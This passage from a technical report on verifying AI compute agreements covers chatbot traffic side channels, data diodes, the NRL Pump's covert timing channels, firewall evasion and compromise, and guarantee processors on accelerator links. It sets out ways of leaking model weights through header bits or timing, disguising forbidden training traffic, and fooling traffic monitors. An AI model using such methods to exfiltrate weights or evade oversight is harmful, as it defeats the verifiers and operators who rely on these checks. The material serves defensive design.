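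The imagined attacker is an internet provider or a government that wants to know who is asking about one sensitive topic. McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and used a language model to help write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version to every chatbot 100 times, inserting extra spaces to keep the services from reusing a stored answer. For comparison, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the sequences of sizes and intervals, and tested them on phrasings of the sensitive question that the classifiers had not seen.

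The main measure combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent, and guessing would score about 50, since nearly half the recorded conversations were on the topic. Using the best classifier for each model, the score was above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest was 71 per cent. Size usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral's large model, classifiers scored 100 per cent using sizes alone and at most 64 per cent using intervals alone.

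A real eavesdropper would have to find rare conversations among many innocent ones. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one sensitive conversation in 10,000 and obtained 100 per cent precision for 17 models, if the attacker accepts catching only 5 to 20 per cent of the targets. That projection is much less certain than the measured scores, because the experiment used fewer than 12,000 innocent questions, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, a classifier that catches a fifth of the targets would flag one target and five innocent conversations for every five targets and 50,000 innocent conversations, a precision of about 17 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, though they expect that more data and longer conversations would help an attacker.

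The simpler defences did not work very well. Adding text of random length to each token, which OpenAI and Microsoft now do, lowered the score for one model from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered another from 98.2 to 94.8, although the drop was larger for most models. Sending dummy packets at random moments lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 and multiplied the traffic by two or three. McDonald and Bar Or think the random text probably removes the practical risk for now. They accept that uniform packets at a fixed rate would protect better but would delay the tokens or waste bandwidth. They also mention NetShaper, a box on the line that reshapes traffic at regular intervals and puts a provable, adjustable limit on what an observer can learn.

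TLS traffic is easier for an eavesdropper to analyze than traffic from an encryptor at the edge of a site, because each TLS conversation has its own visible connection. An encrypted tunnel between two sites mixes the packets of many users, but this hides little when the tunnel has only one active user or one dominant job.

### Secrets and evidence on AI links

Most of the traffic on links between accelerators often comes from one job. A training run tends to repeat the same cycle of calculation and exchange many thousands of times, while a chatbot service responds to users who come and go. An observer of the encrypted links could probably tell the two apart, and might work out how many chips cooperate and how long each step takes. These details are commercial or military secrets to the operator, but a verifier could use them as evidence of whether the operator is keeping a promise.

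The evidence is weaker than the chatbot experiment might suggest, because those services were not trying to deceive anyone. A prover can reshape a forbidden training run's traffic to resemble a chatbot service's, though this slows the run. False alarms also matter, because a verifier that screens 10,000 legitimate jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent has 100 disputes to settle.

Traffic volume is harder to understate than traffic patterns are to fake, because padding can only make traffic look larger than it is. A verifier who counts the encrypted bytes on a link therefore has an upper limit on the data that crossed it, apart from the relatively few bits that timing can convey. The verifier could use this count to check, without keys, a rule that caps how much data separate groups of accelerators may exchange. The cap would have to be low enough to allow for compression and for training methods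 that need less communication.

A constant-rate tunnel is the operator's best protection, and it hides the rest of this evidence because its traffic looks the same whether the chips behind it are training a model or idle. It is also inefficient for traffic that comes in bursts. If each accelerator sends at full speed for one second in every ten, a tunnel at a tenth of the link's speed would need all ten seconds to deliver the burst, and the other chips would have to wait for it. A tunnel at full speed would deliver the burst on time but send padding for the other nine seconds.

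Header fields on AI links need the same attention as on a military encryptor because the links are so fast. A Rubin accelerator's network connection runs at about 0.225 TB/s in each direction, which is 55 million packets per second at 4,096 bytes per packet. Six free bits in each packet's header would be enough to leak a terabyte of model weights in under seven hours.

A guarantee processor could reconcile secrecy with verification by counting the real traffic on the protected side, before the encryptor adds padding, and signing only a total. Everyone outside would still see a constant stream. The signed report would itself be a designed bypass, and the operator would have reason to distrust it because a malicious guarantee processor could use it to leak secrets. A filter under the operator's control could hold the reports to a fixed format and schedule. A report of 1,000 bits once a day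 would average about 0.01 bits per second, far below the 10 bits per second that designers of military systems could accept, although a 256-bit key would still fit into a single report.

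## What does a data diode guarantee?

A data diode guarantees that nothing arriving at its output can travel back to its input. This guarantee is narrower than an encryptor's, but it is complete. An encryptor always lets some information out unencrypted, and its designers can only try to keep the leak small. How useful the diode is depends on which direction the owner installs it in and what else connects the two networks.

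### A photocell and a light source

*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Gedrojc, 2010) describes a diode made by the Dutch company Fox-IT. A security target specifies, for evaluators, what a product should protect and against whom. One optical fibre enters the box from a less sensitive ("low") network, and another leaves it for a more sensitive ("high") network.

Light from the low network falls on a photocell, which converts it into an electrical signal. The signal crosses the box and drives a light source, which sends the same data to the high network. The output has no photocell, so light shone back into it produces no signal. The box contains no logic, firmware or software, and no memory or settings that anyone could change.

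The input port can also send light back to the low network, because an ordinary network card usually needs to receive light before it sets up a link. This light comes from the input side of the diode and does not depend on anything in the high network.

Other diodes achieve the same effect less directly. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode Device* (2006) covers a model that its manufacturer had sped up to one gigabit per second. The faster version used transceivers, which can both send and receive, so the designers grounded the unwanted half of each one. Although the device otherwise behaved exactly as before, the NSA itself examined the new version to confirm that no light could pass from the high side to the low side.

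### Why a diode can reach the highest assurance level

Fox-IT had its diode evaluated at EAL7+, the top level of the Common Criteria (an international scheme for evaluating security products) plus some additional requirements. EAL7 requires a formal model of the security policy, a formal presentation of the high-level design and complete independent testing. This is too much work for most products, as Weissman and Levin found with their gateway.

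The Fort Fox policy allows information to flow from input to output and forbids flow from output to input. There are no users, passwords or exceptions to model. An attacker cannot reprogram the device by sending it a crafted message, because the input passes everything on without interpreting it and the output ignores anything sent to it. One of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor is that it be small enough to analyze and test completely, and a diode meets this requirement better than any encryptor does.

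The evaluation covers only this one property. The only threat in Gedrojc's security target is that someone on the high network sends secrets to the low network through the device, by accident or on purpose. The National Information Assurance Partnership points out that the evaluation did not cover protection for the integrity of the high network's data. For example, a diode that carries email into a classified network will also carry in infected attachments.

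The owner can also install the diode the other way round, with the sensitive network at the input, as a power plant does when it sends out readings. The diode then keeps attacks out but lets secrets leave, and no single diode can prevent both.

### The way around

The security target also lists assumptions about the site, including one, called A.NETWORK, that the diode is the "only method of interconnecting" the low and high networks. If there is a second cable, a wireless card or a laptop that people use on both networks, the diode still works as guaranteed, but secrets can leak around it. Whoever runs the site must therefore meet Anderson's first requirement, that the mechanism is always invoked.

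Removable media are a common way to bypass a diode. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense, disclosed in 2010 that the malicious code had spread through both unclassified and classified systems, from which it could send data to servers under foreign control. A diode on the official connection between two networks doesn't stop people from carrying a drive from one to the other. It may make them less likely to carry one in the direction the diode permits, but anyone with a legitimate reason to send data the other way still needs another route.

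The evaluators of the Tenix diode made the same assumption about other connections, and also assumed that authorised users are not hostile and follow the instructions. Neither assumption is safe if the diode has to constrain the operator of an AI data centre, who can lay a second cable.

### Sending without acknowledgements

On most networks, the receiver acknowledges the data it gets, and the sender resends any data that isn't acknowledged. A diode blocks these acknowledgements, so the sender cannot tell whether a message arrived or whether the receiver is overloaded or switched off.

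The usual remedy begins with a server on each side of the diode. *Arbit Data Diode Security Target* (Hoffmann and Pedersen, 2016) calls them the pitcher and the catcher. The pitcher communicates both ways with computers on its own network, acknowledges their data and sends it through the diode in a one-way format. The catcher reassembles the data and opens new connections on the other side. An application can work almost as usual, but the acknowledgement it receives means only that the pitcher has the message. The one-way property doesn't depend on either server being trustworthy, since both are outside the diode and can run ordinary software.

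Packets can still get lost between the two servers, and the simplest precaution is to send everything twice. Suppose a diode running at 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s) carries about 833,000 packets of 1,500 bytes each second, and one in 10,000 gets lost at random. If the sending server transmits each packet once, the receiving server misses about 83 packets per second. If it transmits each packet twice, the link loses both copies of a packet only about once every four minutes, but the second copies use half the capacity.

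An error-correcting code is more efficient. The pitcher might compute two extra packets from every ten, so that the catcher can rebuild the original ten from any ten of the twelve. Data is then missing only if three or more of the twelve fail to arrive, which happens about once every 18 hours, and the extra packets use a sixth of the capacity. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so engineers also spread the packets of each group over time.

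Neither method helps when the catcher falls behind for long. The pitcher receives no signal to slow down, so the operator has to set a fixed rate that the catcher can always sustain.

### The speed of certified diodes

The diode itself adds little delay because it only repeats a signal. Hoffmann and Pedersen's design handled signals of up to 10.3125 Gb/s, the line rate of 10 Gb/s Ethernet, and aimed for EAL5 with additions. Ten years later BSI (2026), Germany's federal office for information security, certified a 10 Gb/s Arbit diode at EAL7 with one addition. The certificate is valid until February 2031.

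The original Fort Fox certificate lapsed in September 2019, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, but the Dutch certification body TrustCB has certified a successor at EAL7+. NATO's product catalogue page, *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode V3 FFHDD3*, lists versions for 1 and 10 Gb/s. CSEC's *Common Criteria Certificate Advenica Data Diode DD1G Gen 2* (2026) certifies another manufacturer's diode at a lower level, EAL4 with one addition.

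The optics can run faster than this. The equipment maker Patton advertises a diode that reaches 100 Gb/s over four parallel channels. A Rubin accelerator's network connection carries about 1,800 Gb/s in each direction, or about 18 times as much.

### The Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) tried to restore acknowledgements without giving the high network a useful path back. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, start from a simpler device, a buffer between the networks that lets only acknowledgements go from high to low. Even if all acknowledgements are identical, their timing can carry a message. Suppose that an attacker has malicious software on both sides:

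1. The high software stops accepting messages, and the low software keeps sending until the buffer is full.
2. The low software sends one more message. The buffer cannot acknowledge it until the high software takes a message out and frees a place.
3. The high software does so after a time T to signal a 0, or after 2T to signal a 1.
4. The buffer is now full again, and the two programs repeat the last two steps.

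Let N(t) be the number of different sequences of 0s and 1s that fit into a time t. Each sequence ends with either a short signal or a long one, so N(t) = N(t − T) + N(t − 2T). The Fibonacci numbers follow the same rule and grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The channel therefore carries log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits, in each period T. If the attacker also uses delays of 3T, 4T and so on, the capacity rises towards one bit per T. Since T cannot be shorter than the fixed time O that an acknowledgement takes, Kang and Moskowitz put the worst case at

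capacity = 1/O.

If O is one millisecond, this comes to 1,000 bits per second. Weissman and Levin's guidance required designers to close channels above 100 bits per second.

The Pump also buffers messages, but it waits for a random time before it acknowledges each one. It measures how long the high network took to accept each of the last *m* messages, and keeps a moving average, H. It then chooses the average random delay, A, so that the low network waits about as long as H for each acknowledgement:

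A = H − O − pS,

where *p* is the probability that the buffer is full and S the average extra wait when it is. If the low network waited longer than H, the high network would run out of messages. If it waited less, the buffer would fill and the timing channel would open.

The delays follow an exponential distribution, so long delays are rare but any length is possible. A maximum delay would be unsafe because the high software could wait longer than that, and the low software would recognise the signal with certainty.

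Kang and Moskowitz then looked for ways to use the channel anyway. The high software can respond quickly *m* times to bring the average down, pause for *m* × T while the buffer fills, and only then send a signal, which takes at least (2*m* + 1)T in all. If it instead keeps the buffer full, the long pause stays in the average and each signal still takes at least *m*T. It can also signal by moving the average itself, but one slow response changes the average by only 1/*m* of the difference. If the buffer holds *n* messages and *m* is at least as large as *n*, the worst case becomes

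capacity = 1/(*n*O).

With a buffer of 200 messages, the 1,000 bits per second in the example fall to 5. The derivation of this figure is not a proof, because Kang and Moskowitz only judged, without a full analysis, that signalling through the average stays within the bound. They also count at most one bit per signal, although a single delay can in principle encode several.

### What still leaks, and what it costs

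In *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump in Mitigating Covert Timing Channels* (2012), Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, including Kang and Moskowitz, modelled the Pump in certain situations and constructed a scheme for sending information through it. The scheme can deliver only a finite number of bits, however long it runs, if the random delays have no upper limit, but it can go on leaking indefinitely if the delays are limited. Some leak remains in a practical Pump because, as the 1993 paper already noted, it needs a limit or an acknowledgement might never arrive.

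Even a slow leak can matter, because a 256-bit key can leak in less than a minute at 5 bits per second. Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not a sufficient measure of the danger.

Features that make the Pump reliable open further channels. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) discusses these for a version that serves whole networks. The Pump has to tell the low network when a connection fails, so the high software can signal by breaking connections on purpose. To counter this, the design sets a minimum time between reconnections and logs connections that fail often. When the power fails, the Pump sends all outstanding acknowledgements immediately, without their random delays. That seems a reasonable compromise on a guarded military site, but it is less reasonable where the suspected party controls the power.

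According to Kang and Moskowitz, there is almost no performance penalty unless someone attacks, but *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) describes a time penalty for honest users. Both can be right, because when the high network is the bottleneck, slowing the low network to the same pace does not reduce the amount of data delivered, but each sender waits longer for an acknowledgement than it would with a plain buffer that still had room.

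The trade-off is easier to see in a rival design, the Quantized Pump. *Experimental results of covert channel limitation in one-way communication systems* (Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, 1997) proposed it after finding the Pump very hard to analyse. Its high side sends its low side exactly one bit every T seconds, either "faster" or "slower", so the channel can never exceed 1/T bits per second. The buffer must hold everything that arrives while the low network slows down, so its size depends on how sharply each "slower" cuts the rate.

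The buffer sizes below come from Ogurtsov and colleagues' formulas for a leak of 10 bits per second, a top speed of one megabyte per second and a basic step of 10 kilobytes per second. Throughput is relative to a buffer with no protection against covert timing channels.

| Effect of each "slower" | Largest buffer needed | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the rate by one step | 5.05 MB | 100% |
| Cuts the rate by twice as much as the time before | 0.57 MB | 90% |
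| Stops the flow | 0.1 MB | 45% |

With enough memory, then, a strict limit on the leak need not cost any throughput.

NRL finished a hardware version of its Pump in January 2004, eleven years after the first paper. It has separate microprocessors for the high and low sides, much like a red/black encryptor. *The Pump*, by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, reports that about 60 were in use and that the price for US defence customers was 3,000 dollars. Its Ethernet connection ran at 100 megabits per second, a hundredth the speed of today's certified 10 Gb/s diodes.

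### Logs from an AI cluster

Hoffmann and Pedersen suggest using a diode to export logs from a nuclear plant's control system to an outside analyst. An AI cluster could export usage records, or certificates signed by guarantee processors, in the same way. These records are small, can be sent late, and need no reply. The operator would also know that the verifier could not attack the cluster through the connection.

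The guarantee processor can number and sign its records so that the verifier notices a gap, but the verifier cannot ask for the missing record again, and a dishonest operator could blame the diode for the gap. Error-correcting codes make accidental gaps so rare that repeated ones are suspicious. The verifier would need a separate inbound channel to send the cluster an unpredictable test.

The larger problem is that a diode sending data out of the cluster does not keep secrets in. At 10 Gb/s, a terabyte of model weights could leave through it in about 13 minutes. To limit this, the operator could filter the outgoing records, as with the fixed-format reports of a guarantee processor, or use a deliberately slow diode. At 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to send, but the diode could still carry about 11 megabytes of logs a day.

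### Why accelerator links cannot be one-way

Data has to flow in both directions between accelerators. When several chips train a model together, each needs the others' results before it can start the next step. If each chip in a row holds some of the model's layers, data flows forward through the row, and training then sends corrections backward. When the same row runs a chatbot, each new token has to return to the first chip before work on the next token can begin.

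A common method of adding up results across chips arranges them in a ring, where each chip sends data only to the next. Diodes could carry that data, but they would not isolate any chip from the others, because data from each chip can still travel around the ring to all the rest.

The links also need signals in the reverse direction. On PCIe, for example, the receiver acknowledges packets and tells the sender how much buffer space is free, and the sender stops when there is none. Without these signals, the receiver would need enough memory to hold all the data that arrives whenever it pauses. At a Rubin accelerator's network speed, 225 megabytes would arrive during a one-millisecond pause. Reading from another chip's memory also uses both directions, because the request goes one way and the data comes back the other.

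A Pump would supply acknowledgements but not the returning data, and Kang and colleagues limit its use to applications that need very little information back. It is also poorly suited to fast links. If an acknowledgement takes one microsecond instead of one millisecond, the worst-case leak through a plain buffer rises to a million bits per second. To reduce this to 10 bits per second, the Pump on each link would have to hold 100,000 messages, or about 410 megabytes for 4,096-byte packets.

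## How have network firewalls been evaded and compromised?

Accelerator links carry data in both directions, so a device that controls them must filter traffic, as a firewall does. Attackers have defeated firewalls by sending traffic that the firewall and its destination interpret differently, by encrypting content to hide it, and by taking over the firewall itself. A guarantee processor could fail in each of these ways.

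### What a firewall has to infer

The simplest firewall is a packet filter, which compares each packet's addresses, protocol and port number with a list of rules. The port number indicates which service the sender wants, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic. Filtering by port relies on the computer at the other end running that service on that port, which nothing in the network enforces. The filter also checks each packet separately, but networks sometimes split a large packet into fragments, and normally only the first carries the port number.

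A firewall with connection tracking records each open connection. When a computer inside the network contacts a website, the firewall lets the replies in, and it rejects packets that don't belong to a recorded connection. This works as long as the firewall's record matches those of the two computers. The records stop matching if one computer drops the connection and the firewall doesn't detect this.

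Content inspection requires the most inference. The firewall puts the packets in order, joins their contents and searches the result for forbidden material, such as a known attack. It therefore has to reproduce what the receiving program will read, which depends on how the receiving computer handles missing, repeated or damaged packets. A firewall at the edge of a large company's network has to do this for thousands of computers with different operating systems.

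### Two readings of the same packets

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed how unreliable this reconstruction could be. The paper studied intrusion detection systems, which watch a copy of the traffic and raise an alarm when they detect a suspected attack. A firewall that inspects content relies on the same reconstruction but can also block the traffic.

An attacker can hide a forbidden word from the monitor in two ways. The first is to send extra packets that the monitor accepts but the receiving computer rejects. These add stray letters to the monitor's copy of the text, so the monitor finds a harmless string while the computer receives the forbidden word. Ptacek and Newsham call this insertion. The second, evasion, is to send part of the word in a packet that the monitor discards but the computer accepts.

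They tested four popular products with up to 27 sequences of packets, all based on one well-known attack on web servers. An ordinary computer received the same packets to show how a real endpoint would read them. All four products recognised the attack when it arrived normally, but none did in any of the fragmentation tests, even when the fragments arrived complete and in order. Two products also accepted every kind of invalid packet in the insertion tests. The strictest product rejected all of those, but it lost track of a connection after fake requests to open a new one, which the receiving computer ignored.

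The tests were not a fair ranking of the products. Ptacek and Newsham could reach one product only over the internet, at an organisation that already used it, and another was a test version of a general monitoring tool. They also warned that a single bug could cause many failures.

Many of the faults were bugs that the manufacturers could easily fix. But even a monitor that knows every computer's operating system cannot tell from network traffic whether a computer has run out of memory and is discarding packets. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a monitor could not track some connections unless it had a second source of information about which packets the computer had accepted.

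They found two further problems. A monitor has to follow the traffic of every computer it watches, so an attacker can overload it with packets that are easy to send but take a lot of computation to analyse. Some products also responded to an alarm by blocking the apparent source, so an attacker could get an innocent user cut off by forging that user's address.

### Rewriting the traffic

If a monitor cannot predict how an endpoint will interpret ambiguous traffic, a device on the link can remove the ambiguity. In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) proposed a traffic normaliser that rewrites packets before the monitor and the endpoint receive them. It can, for instance, join fragments into a whole packet and discard packets with errors. Rushby's encryptor does something similar when its black side builds a new header for each packet.

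The normaliser is itself a bump in the wire, and *Network Intrusion Detection* describes its drawbacks. The more it rewrites, the more data it must store about each connection, the more it slows traffic, and the more it interferes with features that the two endpoints rely on. The test version handled 100,000 packets per second, which Handley and colleagues thought would be enough for a 100-megabit-per-second link. A Rubin accelerator's network connection can carry 55 million packets per second in each direction.

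### Encrypted content

A firewall can inspect only what it can read. If an employee sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel, the firewall sees the tunnel's packets but not the connections inside. TLS similarly hides the content of web pages and messages. Many companies respond by intercepting TLS:

1. Administrators install the firewall's own certificate on every company computer, so that browsers trust any website the firewall vouches for.
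2. When an employee opens a website, the firewall answers in its place, using a certificate it has just created for that site's name.
3. The firewall decrypts the traffic and inspects it.
4. It opens a second TLS connection to the real website and forwards the data.

The browser can then no longer check the real website's certificate or choose how to encrypt the second connection, so the employee depends on the firewall to do both properly.

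In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) measured how often products that intercept HTTPS connections weaken their encryption. Each browser opens a TLS connection in a characteristic way. If a connection was labelled as coming from Firefox but did not open the way Firefox opens connections, some product had probably intercepted it. The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections in 2015 and 2016, and compared the encryption the intercepting products offered with what the browsers would have offered.

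| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Share of these that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, which delivers content for many websites (US only) | 10.9% | 54% |

The Cloudflare figure is the least certain, because many automated programs pretend to be browsers. The rate was 31 per cent before the researchers filtered these programs out. Much of the interception came from antivirus software on users' computers. Among connections that passed through a separate network device, 62 per cent became less secure and 58 per cent had severe weaknesses that could let an attacker intercept them again.

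Durumeric and colleagues also examined twelve corporate devices. With default settings, eleven exposed connections to known attacks, and one of those, from Microsoft, did not check websites' certificates at all. The twelfth copied the browser's own list of encryption methods. Some manufacturers had written their own TLS code badly, and others shipped software libraries that were years out of date. But interception improved security for some users of old browsers.

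These figures are about ten years old. TLS 1.3, published by the IETF in 2018, dropped many of the weak methods that the study penalised. It also ended the decryption of recorded traffic with a copy of the server's long-term key, so companies that want to inspect content on the network depend more on full interception. But a device that does not check certificates is as dangerous with TLS 1.3 as it was before.

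An interlock that encrypts an AI link can read the data before encrypting it, so it does not need to intercept anyone else's encryption. But an accelerator is programmable, so its operator could encrypt or disguise the data before it reaches the interlock. The guarantee processor could detect this by recomputing a sample of the work, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, because disguised results would not match the declared program's.

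### The Cisco campaigns

A firewall is also a computer exposed to the internet, and since 2024 an espionage group has repeatedly broken into Cisco firewalls. The group's first known campaign is called ArcaneDoor. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to respond to a second campaign. According to CISA's *ED 25-03*, the attackers used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliances (ASA) without logging in. They also altered the memory that holds the start-up software, so their access survived restarts and upgrades.

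Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) analysed the malware in *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025) and noted that the devices were running fully patched software at the time of the investigation. But the models dated from 2012 and lacked secure boot, a cryptographic check on the software that starts a device. The malware could record traffic without administrators seeing it, let the attackers' computers skip the remote-access login, and suppress selected log messages. In the 2024 campaign, the attackers had turned logging off completely, which was easier to notice.

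CISA gave agencies until the end of the next day to install updates and submit copies of the memory from internet-facing ASA hardware. Agencies had five days to disconnect models whose support was ending, and 48 hours to install any later update after its release.

The campaign continued. In April 2026, Cisco (2026) reported another implant, this time on newer models. The attackers had installed it before the owners applied the September fixes. It survived both that upgrade and the commands for restarting the device, but unplugging the power removed it. Cisco advised owners to reinstall all the software and replace every password, certificate and key. According to the news site CyberScoop, CISA discovered the malware, code-named Firestarter, on a federal agency's firewall after network monitoring revealed suspicious connections, so the evidence came from outside the compromised device.

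The two flaws that gave the attackers access were in a web server added to the firewall for remote access, not in the rules for filtering traffic. Anderson's advice to keep a security mechanism small applies here, because every extra feature in the same box gives attackers another possible way in.

CISA has issued several related orders. In *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), FedRAMP told cloud providers to check for affected products from F5, whose devices distribute and filter traffic to servers. In *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026), it gave them two days to deal with flaws in Cisco equipment that connects an organisation's sites.

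A longer-term order, Binding Operational Directive 26-02, covers edge devices (firewalls, routers and similar equipment at the boundary of a network) that their manufacturers no longer support. State-backed attackers use these devices to get into newer systems, according to CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026). Agencies have 12 months to remove the devices on CISA's list, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and at most 18 months for replacements, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026).

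### How often attackers succeed, and how slowly owners patch

The security company VulnCheck found 884 flaws that attackers first exploited in 2025. Edge devices made up 191 of the 672 affected products, or 28 per cent, according to CyberScoop. The share for corporate firewalls is smaller, because consumer routers and other mass-market products accounted for 56 per cent of the exploited edge-device flaws, according to *Network Edge Device Report 2026* (Garrity, 2026).

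In Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, edge devices and remote-access gateways were the target in 22 per cent of the breaches that began with a software flaw, up from 3 per cent a year earlier. In the 2026 report, firewalls, routers and similar equipment were involved in 5 per cent of all breaches, up from 1.5 per cent. Eclypsium, which sells protection for such equipment, acknowledges that part of this increase comes from a change in how Verizon classifies cases.

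Verizon also measured how many known, exploited flaws organisations had fully fixed. The table combines figures reported by SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* and CyberScoop.

| Verizon report | Flaws counted | Fully fixed | Median time to a full fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Edge devices and remote-access gateways | about 54% | 32 days |
| 2025 | All flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws | 38% | 32 days |
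| 2026 | All flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws | 26% | 43 days |

Owners seem to have patched edge devices more often than other products, but still left almost half of the flaws in those devices at least partly unpatched. Even immediate patching would not have been enough, since attackers exploited 29 per cent of the flaws in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) on or before the day each flaw was published.

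Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data in Verizon's latest report end in October 2025. The situation has probably worsened since then, because AI models have begun to find large numbers of flaws. Eclypsium mentions 271 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found in the Firefox browser. Defenders can use such models too, but each flaw the models find is another one for owners to patch.

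### A guarantee processor that interprets traffic

Like a firewall that inspects content, a guarantee processor may have to predict how another machine will handle the data it receives. The effect of a command can depend on what is already in the accelerator's memory, or on the order in which parallel operations finish. If the guarantee processor predicts that effect incorrectly, an operator could run a forbidden job using commands that look like a permitted one.

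Controls on AI chip links would have some advantages over the monitors that Ptacek and Newsham studied. A guarantee processor watches one model of chip, whose manufacturer can specify how it behaves. If the processor can read the accelerator's memory directly, it also has the second source of information that those monitors lacked. An interlock can also act as a normaliser, accepting only a limited set of commands and writing a fresh copy of each for the accelerator. This would somewhat reduce speed and flexibility, and would require new work whenever the manufacturer changes the command format.

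The guarantee processor's code would also be a target. The operator could study the code for months on chips in its own building, with no outside monitoring to reveal the attempt. Someone who took control of the processor could produce false certificates with a genuine key, much as the Cisco attackers produced incomplete logs. Once a verifier discovered this, every earlier certificate from chips with the same flaw would be in doubt.

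Fixing such flaws requires updates, but whoever controls the updates can also change the rule or add a hidden weakness. Someone added such a weakness to ScreenOS, the software on Juniper's firewalls. Many companies also take more than a month to fix flaws that endanger them, and an operator who benefits from a flaw has even less reason to hurry. The verifier could reject certificates from outdated versions after a deadline. A binding limit would require the chip itself to stop working until the operator installed the update.

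The best response to both risks is to make the code that reads untrusted input small, publish it and prove it correct. This is already practical for some formats. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft researchers, generates a parser from a description of a message format, with a computer-checked proof that the parser accepts only valid messages and never reads or writes outside its permitted memory. It can also prove that the parser reads each piece of input only once, which prevents a sender from changing a message in shared memory between the check and its use. Microsoft uses EverParse parsers in the software that connects virtual machines in its cloud.

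A parser like this would remove many of the bugs that let attackers take over a device, so it would need fewer urgent updates. But the proof covers only the parser, so the designers would have to keep features such as remote administration out of the guarantee processor or verify them as well. The proof also shows only that the parser follows the written format. A mismatch between the parser and the accelerator is still possible if the accelerator departs from that format or carries out a valid command differently from its specification. To rule this out, the manufacturer would have to verify or thoroughly test the accelerator's command interface, which is a much smaller task than verifying the whole chip.

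## How did firewalls reach line rate, and what did they give up?

Firewalls reached line rate by doing simple checks in dedicated hardware and by examining most traffic less closely. An interlock would have to make the same compromise, so the speed of its link limits the kind of rule it can enforce.

### 6.7 nanoseconds per packet

The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes long, and the preamble and gap around each frame take up another 20 bytes' worth of time on the line. On a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), such frames can arrive every

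84 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 100 Gb/s = 6.72 nanoseconds,

or about 149 million times per second. A processor core running at 3 GHz has about 20 clock cycles in that time. A single fetch from main memory can take ten times as long, and a core that works through a list of rules one by one would finish only a few of them before the next frame arrived.

Full-sized frames arrive only every 123 nanoseconds, which leaves more time to check each header. Longer frames don't make searching the content any easier, because that work grows with the length of the packet. Search programs usually combine all the forbidden patterns into one state machine, a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input byte. *Hyperflex* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts each step at 7 to 8 cycles, because a table with 500 states takes up about 500 kilobytes and doesn't fit in the processor's fastest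 memory. At that rate, one 3 GHz core could search about 3.2 Gb/s, so a 100 Gb/s link would need about 31 cores for this task alone.

The steps are also hard to divide among cores, since each depends on the state that the previous one reached. Hyperflex, by Liu and colleagues, partly avoids this by turning each input byte into a list of 64 entries, which gives the next state for every possible current state. The processor can combine two such lists before it knows the current state, so it can work on two parts of the text at once. This works for only 64 states, so Hyperflex applies it to the part of the state machine where matching is likely to stay longest and uses the ordinary table for the rest. It reached 8.89 Gb/s, up to 2.27 times the speed of the older method. That is fast for an ordinary processor but far slower than a modern link.

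### Comparing all the rules at once

Firewalls can match packet headers against their rules at line rate using ternary content-addressable memory (TCAM). Ordinary memory looks up data by its memory address, while a TCAM takes the content itself, such as a packet's addresses and port numbers, and compares it with every stored row at the same time. Each position in a row holds 0, 1 or "either", so one row can cover a range of addresses. If several rows match, the first one counts, as in a firewall's list of rules. A search takes the same time for ten rules as for ten thousand. But each row needs its own comparison circuits, so a TCAM uses more space and power than ordinary memory of the same capacity.

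Network switches use TCAMs in a pipeline of stages. Each stage looks up part of the header in a table and carries out a simple action, such as dropping the packet or increasing a counter. New packets enter while earlier ones are still in later stages, so a packet can take much longer than 6.7 nanoseconds to pass through without holding up the next. *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (Singh, Acharya and Kwon, 2025), a survey of programmable switches, explains that these switches handle 100 Gb/s or more because their logic does little beyond moving bits and basic arithmetic. The switches read fields at fixed positions and cannot natively parse formats such as web requests, whose fields vary in order and length.

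Researchers have nevertheless made such switches search packet contents. In DeeP4R, the switch copies each packet and sends the copy through the pipeline repeatedly, cutting one byte off the front each time and advancing a state machine. It forwards the original only if the copy matches no forbidden pattern. Singh and colleagues describe this as inspection at line rate, but every pass uses some of the switch's capacity. At one byte per pass, a payload of 1,000 bytes needs 1,000 passes and puts about 500,000 bytes through the pipeline. Other designs need fewer passes because they read several bytes at a time, but the method still seems better suited to short texts such as web addresses than to bulk data.

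### The fast path

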